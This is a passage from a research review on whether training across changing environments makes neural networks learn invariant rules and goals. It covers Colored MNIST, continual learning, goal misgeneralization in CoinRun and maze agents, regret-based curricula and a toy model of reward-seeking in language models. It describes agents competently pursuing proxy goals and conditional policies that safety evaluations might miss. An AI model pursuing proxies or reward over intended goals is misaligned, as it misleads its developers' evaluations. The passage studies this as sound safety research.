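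Fish may not align gradients reliably. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) measured the angles between Fish's updates and the gradients of individual environments on Colored MNIST and PACS. The angles fluctuated considerably, the environments' gradients agreed less under Fish than under ERM, and Fish did not significantly improve on ERM.

### What slow switching does

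In all these results, the environment changes at nearly every update. With longer stays, a network can learn the toy cue. Suppose that $M=8$, and that sampling errors or a slight overlap with other features keep the cue's weight from falling below 0.001. In the environment where the cue is helpful, the weight grows by 45% per update, so 19 updates in a row are enough to raise it above 1. Random switching at every update hardly ever produces a run that long. But if training stays in that environment for a thousand updates, the network learns the cue completely, then unlearns it in the other environment and learns it again on the next visit.

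Neural networks can lose old skills when they train on something new, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The invariance argument depends on the network forgetting local cues. But a network that forgets easily may also drop the general rule when a local cue becomes useful again, contrary to step 5.

An experiment in *Continual Feature Selection* (Lesort, 2022) shows this kind of instability. Lesort divided CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into two classes, roughly vehicles and animals, and trained networks on ten tasks in turn. Every task used the same photographs with a small coloured square added to each. The square's colour revealed the class, and each task had a new pair of colours. The test photographs had no squares.

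After one task, a network was almost perfect on photographs with squares and close to chance on those without. Over the ten tasks, networks sometimes learned a rule that worked without squares, but easily lost it. All the methods Lesort tried averaged below 70% on the test, compared with 96.73% for a network trained without squares. The photographs never changed, so the features needed for the general rule were available throughout.

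Results depended heavily on how often the cue appeared. When at most 75% of the training photographs had squares, training on one task after another did about as well as any other method, including those designed to find invariances. In every task, learning the objects helped the network classify the remaining photographs, which had no squares.

Lesort also points out that a common remedy for forgetting can preserve a network's reliance on a cue. Some methods limit changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, so if the network solved those tasks with a cue, they protect the cue too. Replay avoids this problem by mixing stored examples from earlier tasks into later training, which makes sequential training more like pooled training. It can expose a cue that works in only one task, but it also brings back the averaging that lets a generally useful cue survive.

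### How fast must the tasks change?

In *Temporal Task Diversity*, Effiezal Aswadi, Britton and colleagues (2026) varied the speed of change directly. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of 16 examples. Each example had eight numbers $x$ and an output $y = t\cdot x + \text{noise}$. The hidden vector $t$, called the task, stayed the same throughout a sequence. The transformer had to predict each output from the examples before it.

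A transformer can do this well in two ways. If training uses a limited set of tasks, it can memorize them and work out from the examples which one it has been given. This is more accurate on those tasks but fails on new ones. It can also use ridge regression, a general method that estimates $t$ from the examples and works for any task. Raventós and colleagues had earlier found that transformers memorize when the set of tasks is small and learn the general method when it is large.

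Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues changed the set of tasks during training. In one version, every task drifted slightly at each of 524,000 updates. In another, each task was replaced at random times, up to 999 times in all. Between 2 and 4,096 tasks were in use at any moment, and every batch drew on all of them. Unlike HeteroSGD, this approach mixed the environments within each update, and only the mixture changed over time.

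The faster the tasks changed, the fewer the transformer needed at any one time to learn the general method, ridge regression. When the set was small and changed slowly, the transformer memorized the current tasks and kept revising what it had memorized for hundreds of thousands of training steps.

With 32 tasks at a time, transformers switched from memorizing to the general method at similar rates of task change in both versions. When tasks drifted, transformers still memorized if a task's correlation with its starting point took about 20,000 updates to fall to 37%, but moved towards the general method if this took about 2,000. When tasks were replaced outright, transformers memorized if a replacement came every 52,000 updates on average, but not if one came every 5,200. So the general method didn't require a change at every update, and a network could keep relearning local solutions even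 though none lasted.

No run converged on either method with only two tasks and the fastest drift in the main experiment. This resembles an objection from the debate over wrapper minds that constant change might keep any stable goal from forming.

The total number of tasks seen in training doesn't explain the results. Many transformers still memorized after seeing more tasks in total than a fixed set would have needed to produce the general method. Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues consider two other explanations. The transformer may respond to the number of tasks in its recent training, having forgotten the rest. Or training may favour stable solutions, because every update reinforces a method that always works, while memorized tasks have to be relearned. Only the second explanation would give the invariance argument support that a larger fixed mixture wouldn't.

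Their experiment can't separate the effect of faster task changes from the effect of more tasks in recent training, because the two increase together. They propose cycling through a fixed pool of tasks, which would make memorizing the current tasks unstable while limiting how many different tasks the transformer is trained on.

### What large-scale training does

Published recipes for large models combine training in turn with mixing. Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues note that such models go through several stages of pretraining and later training, each with different data. They cite, for example, OpenAI's 2022 recipe for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which puts supervised training on human demonstrations before reinforcement learning. One version of the recipe also adds a gradient from the original pretraining data to the reinforcement-learning updates. Within a stage, developers usually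 shuffle data from many sources into each batch.

Shuffling removes most of the oscillation that HeteroSGD depends on. In the example with $M=8$, drawing half of each batch from one randomly chosen environment and half from another is enough to make the cue's weight typically grow by about 1% per update instead of shrinking by 3%. The stages themselves do come in turn, but each can last for thousands of updates, long enough for a network to learn what works in that stage and overwrite some of what it learned before.

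## What happens when the learner can tell the environments apart?

The calculations so far have mostly been for a learner that applies one rule everywhere, so whether a cue that reverses between environments helps depends on its average effect across them. A learner that can recognize the environment can instead follow the cue where it works and do the opposite where it is reversed.

In Colored MNIST with equal shares of all three environments, colour matches the label 60% of the time overall, so a classifier whose input doesn't identify the environment does best by using the digit's shape. It can do much better if the input also identifies the environment.

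| Environment | Following shape | Best rule if the environment is known |
|---|---|---|
| Colour right 90% | 75% | 90% (follow colour) |
| Colour right 80% | 75% | 80% (follow colour) |
| Colour right 10% | 75% | 90% (invert colour) |
| Average | 75% | 87% |

Shape no longer decides any of the answers, because even in the 80% environment the label matches colour 57% of the time when the two cues conflict. The invariant feature therefore drops out, which is close to the opposite of what the invariance argument predicts. Using colour reduces reward in the reversed environment only if the learner doesn't recognize that environment. A conditional rule loses no reward there, so step 4 of the argument, in which training weakens whatever reduces reward, doesn't weaken it. Training on varied environments then rewards the learner for recognizing each environment instead of for relying on the invariant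 feature.

The classifier doesn't have to recognise the environment very accurately to benefit from using colour. Suppose it gets a hint about whether the environment is reversed, and the hint is unrelated to the digit and its colour. If the hint is right 80% of the time, only 11% of the images marked as ordinary come from the reversed environment. Colour is the better cue when that share is below 13%, so the best rule follows colour on those images and shape on the rest. By the same calculation, the best rule ignores a hint that is right less than about 76% of the time. If the hint is right more than 89% of the time, the best rule also uses colour on the images marked as reversed, but inverts it.

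### Where the information comes from

Ordinary ERM can learn a conditional rule if the input shows which environment it came from. A watermark on every image from the reversed environment would be enough, even without environment labels.

Without a watermark, a single coloured digit gives little information about which environment it came from. The only clue is whether its colour agrees with its shape, and the best pooled rule already uses that. A batch of unlabelled images is much more informative, because colour and shape agree in 70%, 65% and 30% of the images in the three environments. A classifier that reads digits correctly can detect a reversal from 25 images with about 94% accuracy or better, by checking whether colour and shape agree in more than half of them.

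Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, turned this idea into a general method. An ordinary classifier computes $f(x)$ from one input. Theirs computes $f(\hat P_X, x)$, where $\hat P_X$ is the whole collection of unlabelled inputs from the same environment. They prove that the best function of this kind matches the best rule for each new environment, without any labels from it, if the inputs' distribution fully determines how labels depend on inputs:

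$$P(Y\mid X) = F(P_X).$$

They built an artificial task that satisfies this condition. Each environment was a set of points inside a tilted ellipse, and a point's class depended on which side of the long axis it was on. The tilt varied between environments over a range of 90 degrees. Pooled training did no better than guessing, however many environments or examples it had. The new method did far better and improved with more of both. It also beat pooled training at predicting the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, where each patient was an environment. In that task, the distribution of a patient's recordings was informative about the best rule but didn't determine it.

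In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on sequences of images, each sequence from a single environment, to predict each image's label from that image and the unlabelled ones before it. The ideal version of this method makes the same predictions as ERM when there are no earlier images, and approaches the best rule for an environment seen in training as it gets enough earlier images from that environment.

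The clearest gain was on handwritten characters, where each writer was an environment. A vertical stroke may be the digit 1 in one person's handwriting and a letter in another's. On new writers, Gupta and colleagues' method scored 78.7% without context and 87.2% with 25 unlabelled characters as context, while ERM scored 79.3%. When they trained on sequences that mixed writers, accuracy with context fell to about 81%, so most of the gain depended on recognizing the writer. But on tumour images from different hospitals, their method scored 92.0% without context and 90.8% with it, compared with 68.6% for ERM, so the training helped there for some reason other than recognition of the new hospital.

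Context also helps on DomainBed. *Fishr* (2021) reports that adaptive risk minimization, which uses unlabelled test images, averaged 56.2% on Colored MNIST. ERM averaged 51.5%, and every other method was between 51% and 53%. Even the best pooled rule would average only 53.3%. The extra accuracy probably comes from the two tasks that include the reversed environment in training, where a method can learn when to follow colour.

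Recognizing the environment doesn't always help. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues, 2023) shows that context can help only if it provides more information about the environment than the input does, and if knowing the environment helps predict the label even when the input is known. PACS fails the first condition because one picture is almost always enough to tell a sketch from a photograph. On Office-Home, even giving the classifier the environment directly didn't improve its performance.

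### Choosing when to trust a cue

A learner can also decide separately for each environment which cues to use. In *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, Zuo and Wang (2026) use the pooled data to fit one predictor for each subset of the available features. They then train a selector to choose among these predictors based on summaries of the unlabelled inputs, such as means, variances and correlations.

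One test used bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., treating each of 730 days as an environment and predicting hourly demand from four weather measurements. Ordinary regression had a mean squared error of 35.1, and the selector reduced it to 33.8. A more flexible method, which adjusted every coefficient to the day's weather summary, reached 30.4. A method that accepts only invariant features did worst, at 47.4, because it found no set of features with a stable relation to demand and therefore ignored the weather. On census data, with US states as environments, both adaptive methods improved on ordinary regression by less than 1%.

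Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, give a theoretical reason to expect such failures. They prove that requiring a representation to be exactly invariant across more environments can never increase the information it retains about the label, and may reduce it. They propose a network with several "experts", each trained to be invariant only across the environments it serves, and a router that weights the experts according to the input. They report better results than strong existing methods on DomainBed datasets, and a smaller decline as environments are added.

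A learner can also use differences between training environments to find a single rule that holds up better in new ones, rather than a conditional rule. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) considers cases where the environment itself affects the label, as when hospitals use different criteria for the same diagnosis. Its model gives each training environment its own adjustment, which raises or lowers all predictions for that environment. For a new environment, the model averages over the adjustments that such an environment might have, without inferring which one applies. On four molecular screening tasks, this scored between 77% and 91%, compared with 65% to 81% for ERM, whose results varied widely between runs. It also came closest to the best possible accuracy on a variant of Colored MNIST, including in environments where colour's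 effect was reversed.

### General mechanisms, conditional policies and churn

In 2026, AI safety researchers proposed a taxonomy of what training produces when its objective keeps changing. It sorts outcomes by how distinguishable the environments are (how much computation it takes to tell which one is present) and how much structure they share (how far skills learned in one carry over to another).

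| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Much shared structure | One general mechanism | One general mechanism |
| Little shared structure | Conditional policy | Churn |

A conditional policy has a specialist for each environment and a thin layer that chooses between them. In churn, each phase of training partly overwrites what the last one taught, because the environments require conflicting behaviour and the system can't tell which to apply. In the discussion of the proposal, a commenter suggested switching speed as a third factor, since slow switching gives training more time to fit each environment. The proposers agreed, but treated switching speed as part of the pressure to share structure.

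The taxonomy is informal, and Colored MNIST shows a gap in it. Shape is a shared structure that works in all three environments, yet a learner that can tell them apart gains 12 points by switching between colour rules. The outcome therefore depends on how much a specialized rule adds to the general one, as well as on whether a general one exists. Churn also depends on training on the environments one after another. If every update mixes the conflicting environments, a learner that can't tell them apart learns a compromise.

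Another commenter doubted that a conditional policy is distinct from a generalist, because a policy that checks which environment it is in and acts accordingly is also one mechanism that works everywhere, which fits the definition of a generalist. The proposers largely agreed. They replied that the categories nest inside one another, and that calling something a generalist means treating its internal conditions as a black box.

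In transformers that learn from context, a conditional policy is hard to distinguish from a general method. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes the same split between memorizing and a general method as in the regression experiments, but in transformers trained on sequences from a fixed number of random processes. Memorizing is clearly a conditional policy, since the transformer first identifies the process and then applies that process's rule. But the general method also adapts to the context, by estimating the rule from frequencies in the sequence.

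*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) confirms across several settings that more varied training favours the general method. But this method isn't an invariant rule in the sense the invariance argument needs. In Colored MNIST, a similar method would estimate from a batch of images how reliable colour is, then rely on colour accordingly. Training on thousands of environments with different colour reliabilities could therefore teach a network to use colour skilfully without ever teaching it to ignore colour.

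### Unfamiliar environments

A conditional rule's behaviour in a new environment depends on the signal it uses to tell the training environments apart. Suppose all the training images from the reversed environment, and no others, have a watermark. A network could learn to reverse its colour-based prediction when an image has a watermark, or when colour and shape disagree for most images in a large batch. The table compares these two rules with one that predicts from shape.

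| Environment | Follow shape | Invert colour if there is a watermark | Invert colour if most of the batch disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three training environments | 75% | 87% | 87% |
| New: colour right 10%, no watermark | 75% | 10% | 90% |
| New: colour right 90%, watermark | 75% | 10% | 90% |
| New: colour right 50% | 75% | 50% | 50% |

Both conditional rules are right 87% of the time on fresh images from the training environments, so that score can't distinguish them. Anyone choosing by it would also prefer either of them to the shape rule, the only one of the three that never does badly. *Fishr*, citing work by D'Amour and colleagues, raises the general problem that predictors with equally good scores in familiar environments can behave very differently in new ones. The paper proposing the taxonomy draws the same conclusion about safety evaluations, in which the active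 specialist may not be the one that is active elsewhere.

A tester would have to vary the watermark and colour's reliability separately to expose the watermark rule, for example by adding watermarks to images from an ordinary environment. That requires some idea of what the network uses to recognize environments. Seeing the network invert its use of colour in the reversed environment wouldn't be enough, because both conditional rules do that.

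Gupta and colleagues prove that a method like theirs can make the best possible predictions in some new environments, assuming that each class forms a bell-shaped cluster of inputs. Unlabelled inputs can reveal where the clusters are but not which class each belongs to, so the method assigns classes to clusters based on the most similar training environment. The guarantee therefore covers only new environments that resemble a real training environment more closely than they resemble a training environment with its two classes swapped. Gupta and colleagues also warn that such learners might "zoom in" on harmful spurious correlations that predict well in certain environments.

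Adapting to an environment far outside the training range can be much worse than not adapting. In Zuo and Wang's census experiment, one version of the fully flexible method used a fixed summary of each state's population. Alaska's summary was far from those of the training states, and the method's squared error there was 24.1, compared with 0.8 for ordinary regression and 0.9 for Zuo and Wang's own method. In this experiment, their method multiplied each feature by a weight between 0 and 1 within a single predictor, rather than choosing among predictors, so it could reduce a feature's influence but not increase or reverse it.

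A learner could instead check whether the environment is new and fall back on a safer rule if it is. Müller and colleagues tried this on Colored MNIST. They trained on the two original environments, used a batch of images to detect the reversed one, and assumed that a classifier based on shape was available. Switching to that classifier in unfamiliar environments gave 84.1% accuracy on familiar data and 73.1% in the reversed environment, whereas ordinary training gave 84.6% and 10.2%. When they tried to detect the change from single images, accuracy in the reversed environment was only 14.0%. Detecting a new environment also doesn't provide a rule that works there. In another test, they trained on bicycle rentals from every season except winter. Their detector recognized winter perfectly, but the predictor's error there was still nearly three times as large as in the familiar seasons.

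Some differences between environments cannot be detected from unlabelled inputs. In an example from Zuo and Wang, an outcome depends on a hidden cause $C_1$ and a visible cause $C_2$, and the learner also has a cue $X = C_1 - C_2 + \text{noise}$. Adding $C_2$ to $X$ leaves $C_1$ plus noise, which is the learner's only evidence about the hidden cause. If $C_1$ and the noise both have variance 1, the best weight on this evidence is 1/2. If the variance of $X$ then rises by 8, the best weight becomes 0.9 when the increase comes from the hidden cause, but 0.1 when it comes from the noise. With normally distributed variables, the unlabelled data have the same distribution in both cases, so no rule based on them can always choose the right weight.

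## What do reinforcement-learning agents keep when their training levels vary?

The invariance argument is about goals, but the evidence so far has been mostly about predictions. Researchers have tested goals more directly with small game-playing agents. The experiments vary how often the training levels separate a goal from its proxy, or change the goal partway through training. In most of these games, pursuing the intended goal earns the most reward available in every level, so averaging reward across levels gives the proxy no advantage. Even if only one level in a million separates the two, the intended goal earns a higher average reward in theory. Agents often learn the proxy anyway, and how often they do depends on the mixture of levels, the order of training and what the agent learned first.

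### A few randomly placed coins

In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. The coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" lead to the same actions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment that varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin, then tested each agent on levels where the coin was always randomly placed. Agents that had never trained on such levels mostly ran past the coin to the end. With randomly placed coins in 2% of training levels, agents went for the coin much more reliably, and larger shares helped further.

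An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, an agent trained only with the coin at the end collected it in 59% of levels where the coin was placed randomly. A rule that moved right at random did only 3.6 percentage points worse, and the agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters may explain even that difference.

These figures also suggest, as a rough estimate, that agents needed only a small incentive to learn to go for the coin. If an agent that ignores the coin still gets it in about 55% of the random levels, it loses less than 1% of the available reward when those levels make up 2% of training. Colored MNIST needed a much higher share of reversed images, 13%, because ignoring colour made predictions worse on ordinary images, whereas going for the coin loses no reward on ordinary levels.

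The range of positions matters as well as the share of levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to pursue coins anywhere. The range had to be wider in mazes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that when experimenters placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner, agents kept using the location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

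### How rare can disambiguating levels be?

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied smaller shares of disambiguating levels, down to one in 100,000. They first proved that ordinary training can fail when these levels are rare. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training finds some policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If disambiguating levels make up a share $\alpha \le \varepsilon$ of training, a policy that pursues the proxy in every level meets this condition. It loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each disambiguating level, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. The theorem shows only that training could end with this policy.

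They then trained agents in three grid-based games, each with a mouse in a maze:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, and the proxy is to go to that corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns reward by opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Training levels usually have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is a good habit. In the disambiguating levels there are 10 keys and 3 chests, and most of the keys are useless.

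When training levels were drawn at random from a fixed mixture, agents pursued the proxy in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests unless disambiguating levels made up at least around 10% of the mixture. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The agents that pursued the proxy did well in ordinary levels but competently pursued the wrong goal in disambiguating ones.

Two further experiments on Cheese on a Dish show that the thresholds depend on the training setup. The agent's input in that game is a stack of grids, and the main experiments marked the dish's position on six of them but the cheese's on only one. When the dish was also marked on only one grid, training on randomly sampled levels worked fairly well even when few were disambiguating. Each extra grid made the dish easier to learn and the proxy harder to remove. Longer training helped a little. With 0.1% disambiguating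 levels, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish when training continued past the usual 200 million steps, but at lower shares 1.5 billion steps were not enough.

### Curricula that look for regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared random sampling with curricula that choose levels by *regret*, the gap between the best return anyone could get in a level and the return the agent actually gets:

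$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta),$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\theta$ the level and $V$ the expected return. A mouse that always takes the shortest path to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there. When the cheese is somewhere else within reach, the mouse's regret is close to 1. A curriculum that prefers high-regret levels therefore picks out the very levels in which the proxy fails, and nobody has to know in advance what the proxy is. Once the mouse learns to find the cheese in those levels, their regret falls and the curriculum moves on.

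The simpler of the two curricula, robust prioritized level replay, samples levels from the original mixture, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest regret in a store of 4,096. The agent trains only on levels from the store, so it can train repeatedly on a disambiguating level that random sampling would use once. The other curriculum, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of stored levels, for instance by moving a wall or the mouse's starting point, so one rare level can produce many similar ones.

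In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method produced agents that pursued the cheese when 1% of the sampled levels were disambiguating, while random sampling needed 10%. The best combination, ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret, worked well in all three games at every nonzero share the researchers tested, including 0.001%. At that share, their batch sizes imply that 200 million steps of random sampling would include about 16 disambiguating levels out of 1.6 million. When the researchers let ACCEL's edits move the cheese, the original mixture didn't need to contain any disambiguating levels.

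A theorem also supports this approach. If a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable, its average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mixture of levels, however many are disambiguating. This is because an agent that can see the whole level could in principle act optimally in each one, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. The policy's regret is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ on every mixture.

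This makes step 3 of the invariance argument, which requires conflicts to occur often enough, much easier to satisfy. It doesn't help with step 5, which requires that there be no easier way to handle those conflicts than discarding the cue. The theorem limits how much reward an agent can lose in levels the curriculum could have chosen, but an agent could meet its conditions by using a giant table with a separate route for every maze, or a conditional rule to head for the corner whenever the cheese is there.

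In practice, the curricula fell short of the theorem. Most failed when disambiguating levels were too rare, since replay cannot repeat a level it has never sampled. Some agents that did well overall still handled particular cheese positions badly. Regret was also hard to estimate. When it wasn't calculated exactly, the estimate used the highest return so far in a level in place of the best possible return. In Keys and Chests, agents rarely got a high return by luck when chests were scarce, so the estimated regret was too low in the levels where it mattered, and ACCEL did worse than random sampling.

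Choosing levels only because the agent scores badly in them doesn't work either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, and in most runs of Cheese in the Corner about 80% of the stored levels had cheese that the mouse couldn't reach, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The agents learned hardly anything. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because regret is zero in a level that nobody can solve.

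All of this assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge might not be true. Regret depends on the reward the developers supply. If a coding task has faulty tests, for example, an agent that writes correct code has high regret, so a curriculum that favors high regret would train on that task more.

### Corner first, cheese later

An agent that ends up pursuing the cheese may have pursued the corner first. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a simplified version of Cheese in the Corner. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. At first the agents moved up or left at random, regardless of what they saw. Then they went to the top left region, passing through the cheese if it was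 on the way, and only later went straight to the cheese. Regret dropped sharply at each change, while the local learning coefficient, a measure of the solution's complexity, rose.

Their theory concerns an idealized Bayesian learner, which favours the type of policy with the lowest value of roughly

$$nG+\lambda\log n,$$

where $n$ is the amount of experience, $G$ the regret and $\lambda$ the complexity. With little experience, the simple corner policy wins despite its regret. The cheese policy has no regret but is more complex by some amount $\Delta\lambda$, so it takes over once $n/\log n$ exceeds $\Delta\lambda/G$, where $G$ is now the corner policy's regret. If disambiguating levels become ten times rarer, $G$ falls to a tenth, and the change needs somewhat more than ten times the experience. That would fit the results of longer training in Cheese on a Dish, where extra steps helped at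 a share of 0.1% but not enough at lower shares. On this account, a proxy is often an early stage of learning, and training can simply stop too soon.

Some disambiguating levels matter more than others. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, removed from training the levels where the cheese is one cell away from the corner along one wall and the mouse starts somewhere along the other wall. These levels make up at most 22 of the 14,520 possible placements of mouse and cheese. Without them, 67 of 100 agents reached the cheese-seeking phase, compared with 89 of 100 in a control that removed other positions and 96 of 105 with nothing removed. A corner-seeking mouse ends up beside the cheese in these levels, so a small departure from its usual route is presumably enough for it to discover the reward.

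By the end of training, successful agents went straight to the cheese wherever they started, so their behaviour no longer showed their earlier tendency to go to the corner. The network still contained traces of it. Elliott and colleagues calculated how the complexity of each part of the network would change if training gave slightly more weight to a particular starting position. The response was different for positions that the corner policy already handled well. They suggest that the network kept a simpler routine for those positions, left over from the corner phase, and built a more complex one for the rest.

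With further training, the spread of these responses shrank about sevenfold, although the agent's behaviour barely changed. This is some evidence that long training removes traces that no longer affect reward. But some of the traces may not come from the proxy. Agents trained with the cheese spread evenly over the whole grid also usually treated one or two directions as special, and those directions varied from run to run.

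### Changing the goal between stages

In the experiments so far, the intended goal stayed the same. Brown and Young (2026) changed it in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents moved through small mazes to reach an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents each trained on a single object, one agent for each combination of three colours and four shapes. Another 96 each trained on one object for three million steps and then on a second for three million more. The main analysis covers all 108 agents.

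Brown and Young tested each agent by putting it in mazes with two objects and recording which one it reached first, if either. They used every pair from a set of 24 objects, which gave 276 test environments, and ran 100 episodes in each. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that no agent had trained to pursue.

Training had given the agents no reason to make sensible choices between unfamiliar objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted a score for every object using three quarters of the pairs, then used the scores to predict the agent's choices in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the agent chose the higher-scoring object more often in 89.7% of those remaining pairs. This means an agent's choices fit a single ranking of objects reasonably well, though it does not yet explain where the ranking comes from.

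Part of the explanation is that some features are easier to learn than others. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses mattered most. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds. Black, the colour of the maze walls, mattered least.

The rest depends on the order of the two stages and how much they overlap. When both goals shared a feature, the agent valued it more than if it had appeared only in the second goal. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross developed a stronger preference for red. This gives the invariance argument some support, because red was the only feature rewarded in both stages.

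However, the same agent had a much weaker preference for crosses than one trained on red crosses alone. It could already find the new goal by looking for red, so the cross shape added little, much as in gradient starvation. An invariant feature can therefore grow stronger while limiting how much value new features gain in a later stage, and older features keep the value they already had. When two goals shared a feature, agents often had a much weaker preference for the cross shape if it was introduced in the second stage rather than the first. Without a shared feature, order made no strong difference.

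The result hardest to reconcile with the invariance argument is that changing an agent's goal added to what it pursued instead of narrowing it. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross learned to like crosses, but it also kept a strong preference for blue objects and diamonds. Across all the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than they did in comparable agents that had never trained on them. Agents trained on more varied features also pursued more kinds of object in the tests.

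This counts against the idea that change alone removes local goals. It is less informative about step 4, in which training weakens a goal that reduces reward. In the second stage, these agents saw only red crosses, so their preference for blue diamonds never reduced their reward. Brown and Young trained another 190 agents, many of them with a second, unrewarded object in the maze as a distraction, but excluded them from the analysis of persistence. A direct test would use the old goal as the distraction and measure how quickly the agent stops pursuing it.

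### A model of how values build up

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's choices from its training history alone, with a method they call *latent policy gradients*. Their model replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, from which it calculates a value for each colour and shape. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and the agent is more likely to go to an object with a higher value. Each stage of training adjusts the ten numbers until the current goal's value reaches a fixed target. A larger share of the adjustment goes to features that are easier to learn.

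A simplified version shows how this produces the effects above. Suppose every feature is equally easy to learn and starts at zero, and the target value for a goal is 1. Training on a red diamond raises red and diamond to 0.5 each. A red cross then starts the second stage at 0.5, so training adds only another 0.5, split between red and cross.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
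| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The full model uses the same 57 settings for all 298 agents. It predicted the preferred object correctly in 87.7% of clear cases, or 79.0% when Brown and Young excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last stage did clearly worse, at 77.3% and 71.7%. But a version that treated both stages as simultaneous did almost as well as the full model, so the order of the stages explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

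The simplified model also predicts that if training continued for longer, alternating between red diamonds and red crosses, the value of red would settle at 2/3 and that of each shape at 1/3. Brown and Young did not test this. With $k$ different red shapes in rotation, the values would approach $k/(k+1)$ for red and $1/(k+1)$ for each shape, or 0.91 and 0.09 with ten shapes. The values of local features would shrink as the number of overlapping goals grew, but never reach zero. If the goals had nothing in common, as with the blue diamond and the red cross, alternating between them would not weaken either.

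In the model, this changes when the maze also contains a distraction, meaning a second, worthless object. Training then also lowers the value of that object's features, as step 4 would predict. A version of the model fitted only to agents trained without distractions predicted the choices of agents trained with distractions with a similar error, which indirectly supports this part of the model.

### What agents this small leave out

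Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with one type of network and at most two stages. The preference for shapes over colours probably comes from that type of network, and other designs might keep different habits. More fundamentally, all the agents began with random weights. They had no values before the first stage and no knowledge of the world beyond a maze or a video game. A language model starts reinforcement learning with many concepts and habits from earlier training, so it may already have a suitable broad motive for reward to strengthen, but it may also have many local ones.

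The maze experiments also leave the dispute over step 5 largely unresolved. An agent that deals with only a corner, a dish or two coloured shapes has plenty of capacity for a separate drive for each, so its training doesn't test whether a rich enough environment would force it to replace those drives with something general. The maze agents also can't work out that they are in training, so these experiments can't test for deceptive alignment.

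## Does adding environments to language-model training favour general motives over local ones?

Reinforcement learning can strengthen both a language model's broad motives, such as wanting a high score, and its local habits, each suited to one kind of task. Adding environments might favour broad motives, because a broad motive strengthened in one environment is also stronger in the others, while the model has to learn each local habit separately. Toy models make this argument precise, but the experiments on real language models mostly measure something slightly different.

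### A race between reward-seeking and local skill

The broad motive in *Physics of RL* is reward-seeking, loosely defined as a habit of reasoning about how to get reward, across many environments, and then acting on that reasoning. The model divides attempts at a task into those that involve such reasoning and those that don't. In environment $i$, let $p_i$ be the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, $s_i$ the average reward of such attempts, and $\ell_i$ the average reward of all others. Expected reward is then

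$$R_i = p_i s_i + (1-p_i)\,\ell_i.$$

The local skill $\ell_i$ comes from heuristics that work in one environment and may not help elsewhere. The skill gap is $s_i-\ell_i$.

Each of the three quantities is a sigmoid function of an underlying number, its log-odds, which keeps it between 0 and 1. If training moves these numbers in whatever direction raises expected reward, then for a single environment

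$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{logit}\,p = a_p\,p(1-p)(s-\ell),$$

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{logit}\,s = a_s\,p\,s(1-s),\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{logit}\,\ell = a_\ell\,(1-p)\,\ell(1-\ell).$$

The constants $a_p$, $a_s$ and $a_\ell$ are "learnabilities", which set how fast each quantity responds to training. In the first equation, reward-seeking spreads as long as it earns more reward than the alternative, but very slowly while it is rare. In the other two, each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it.

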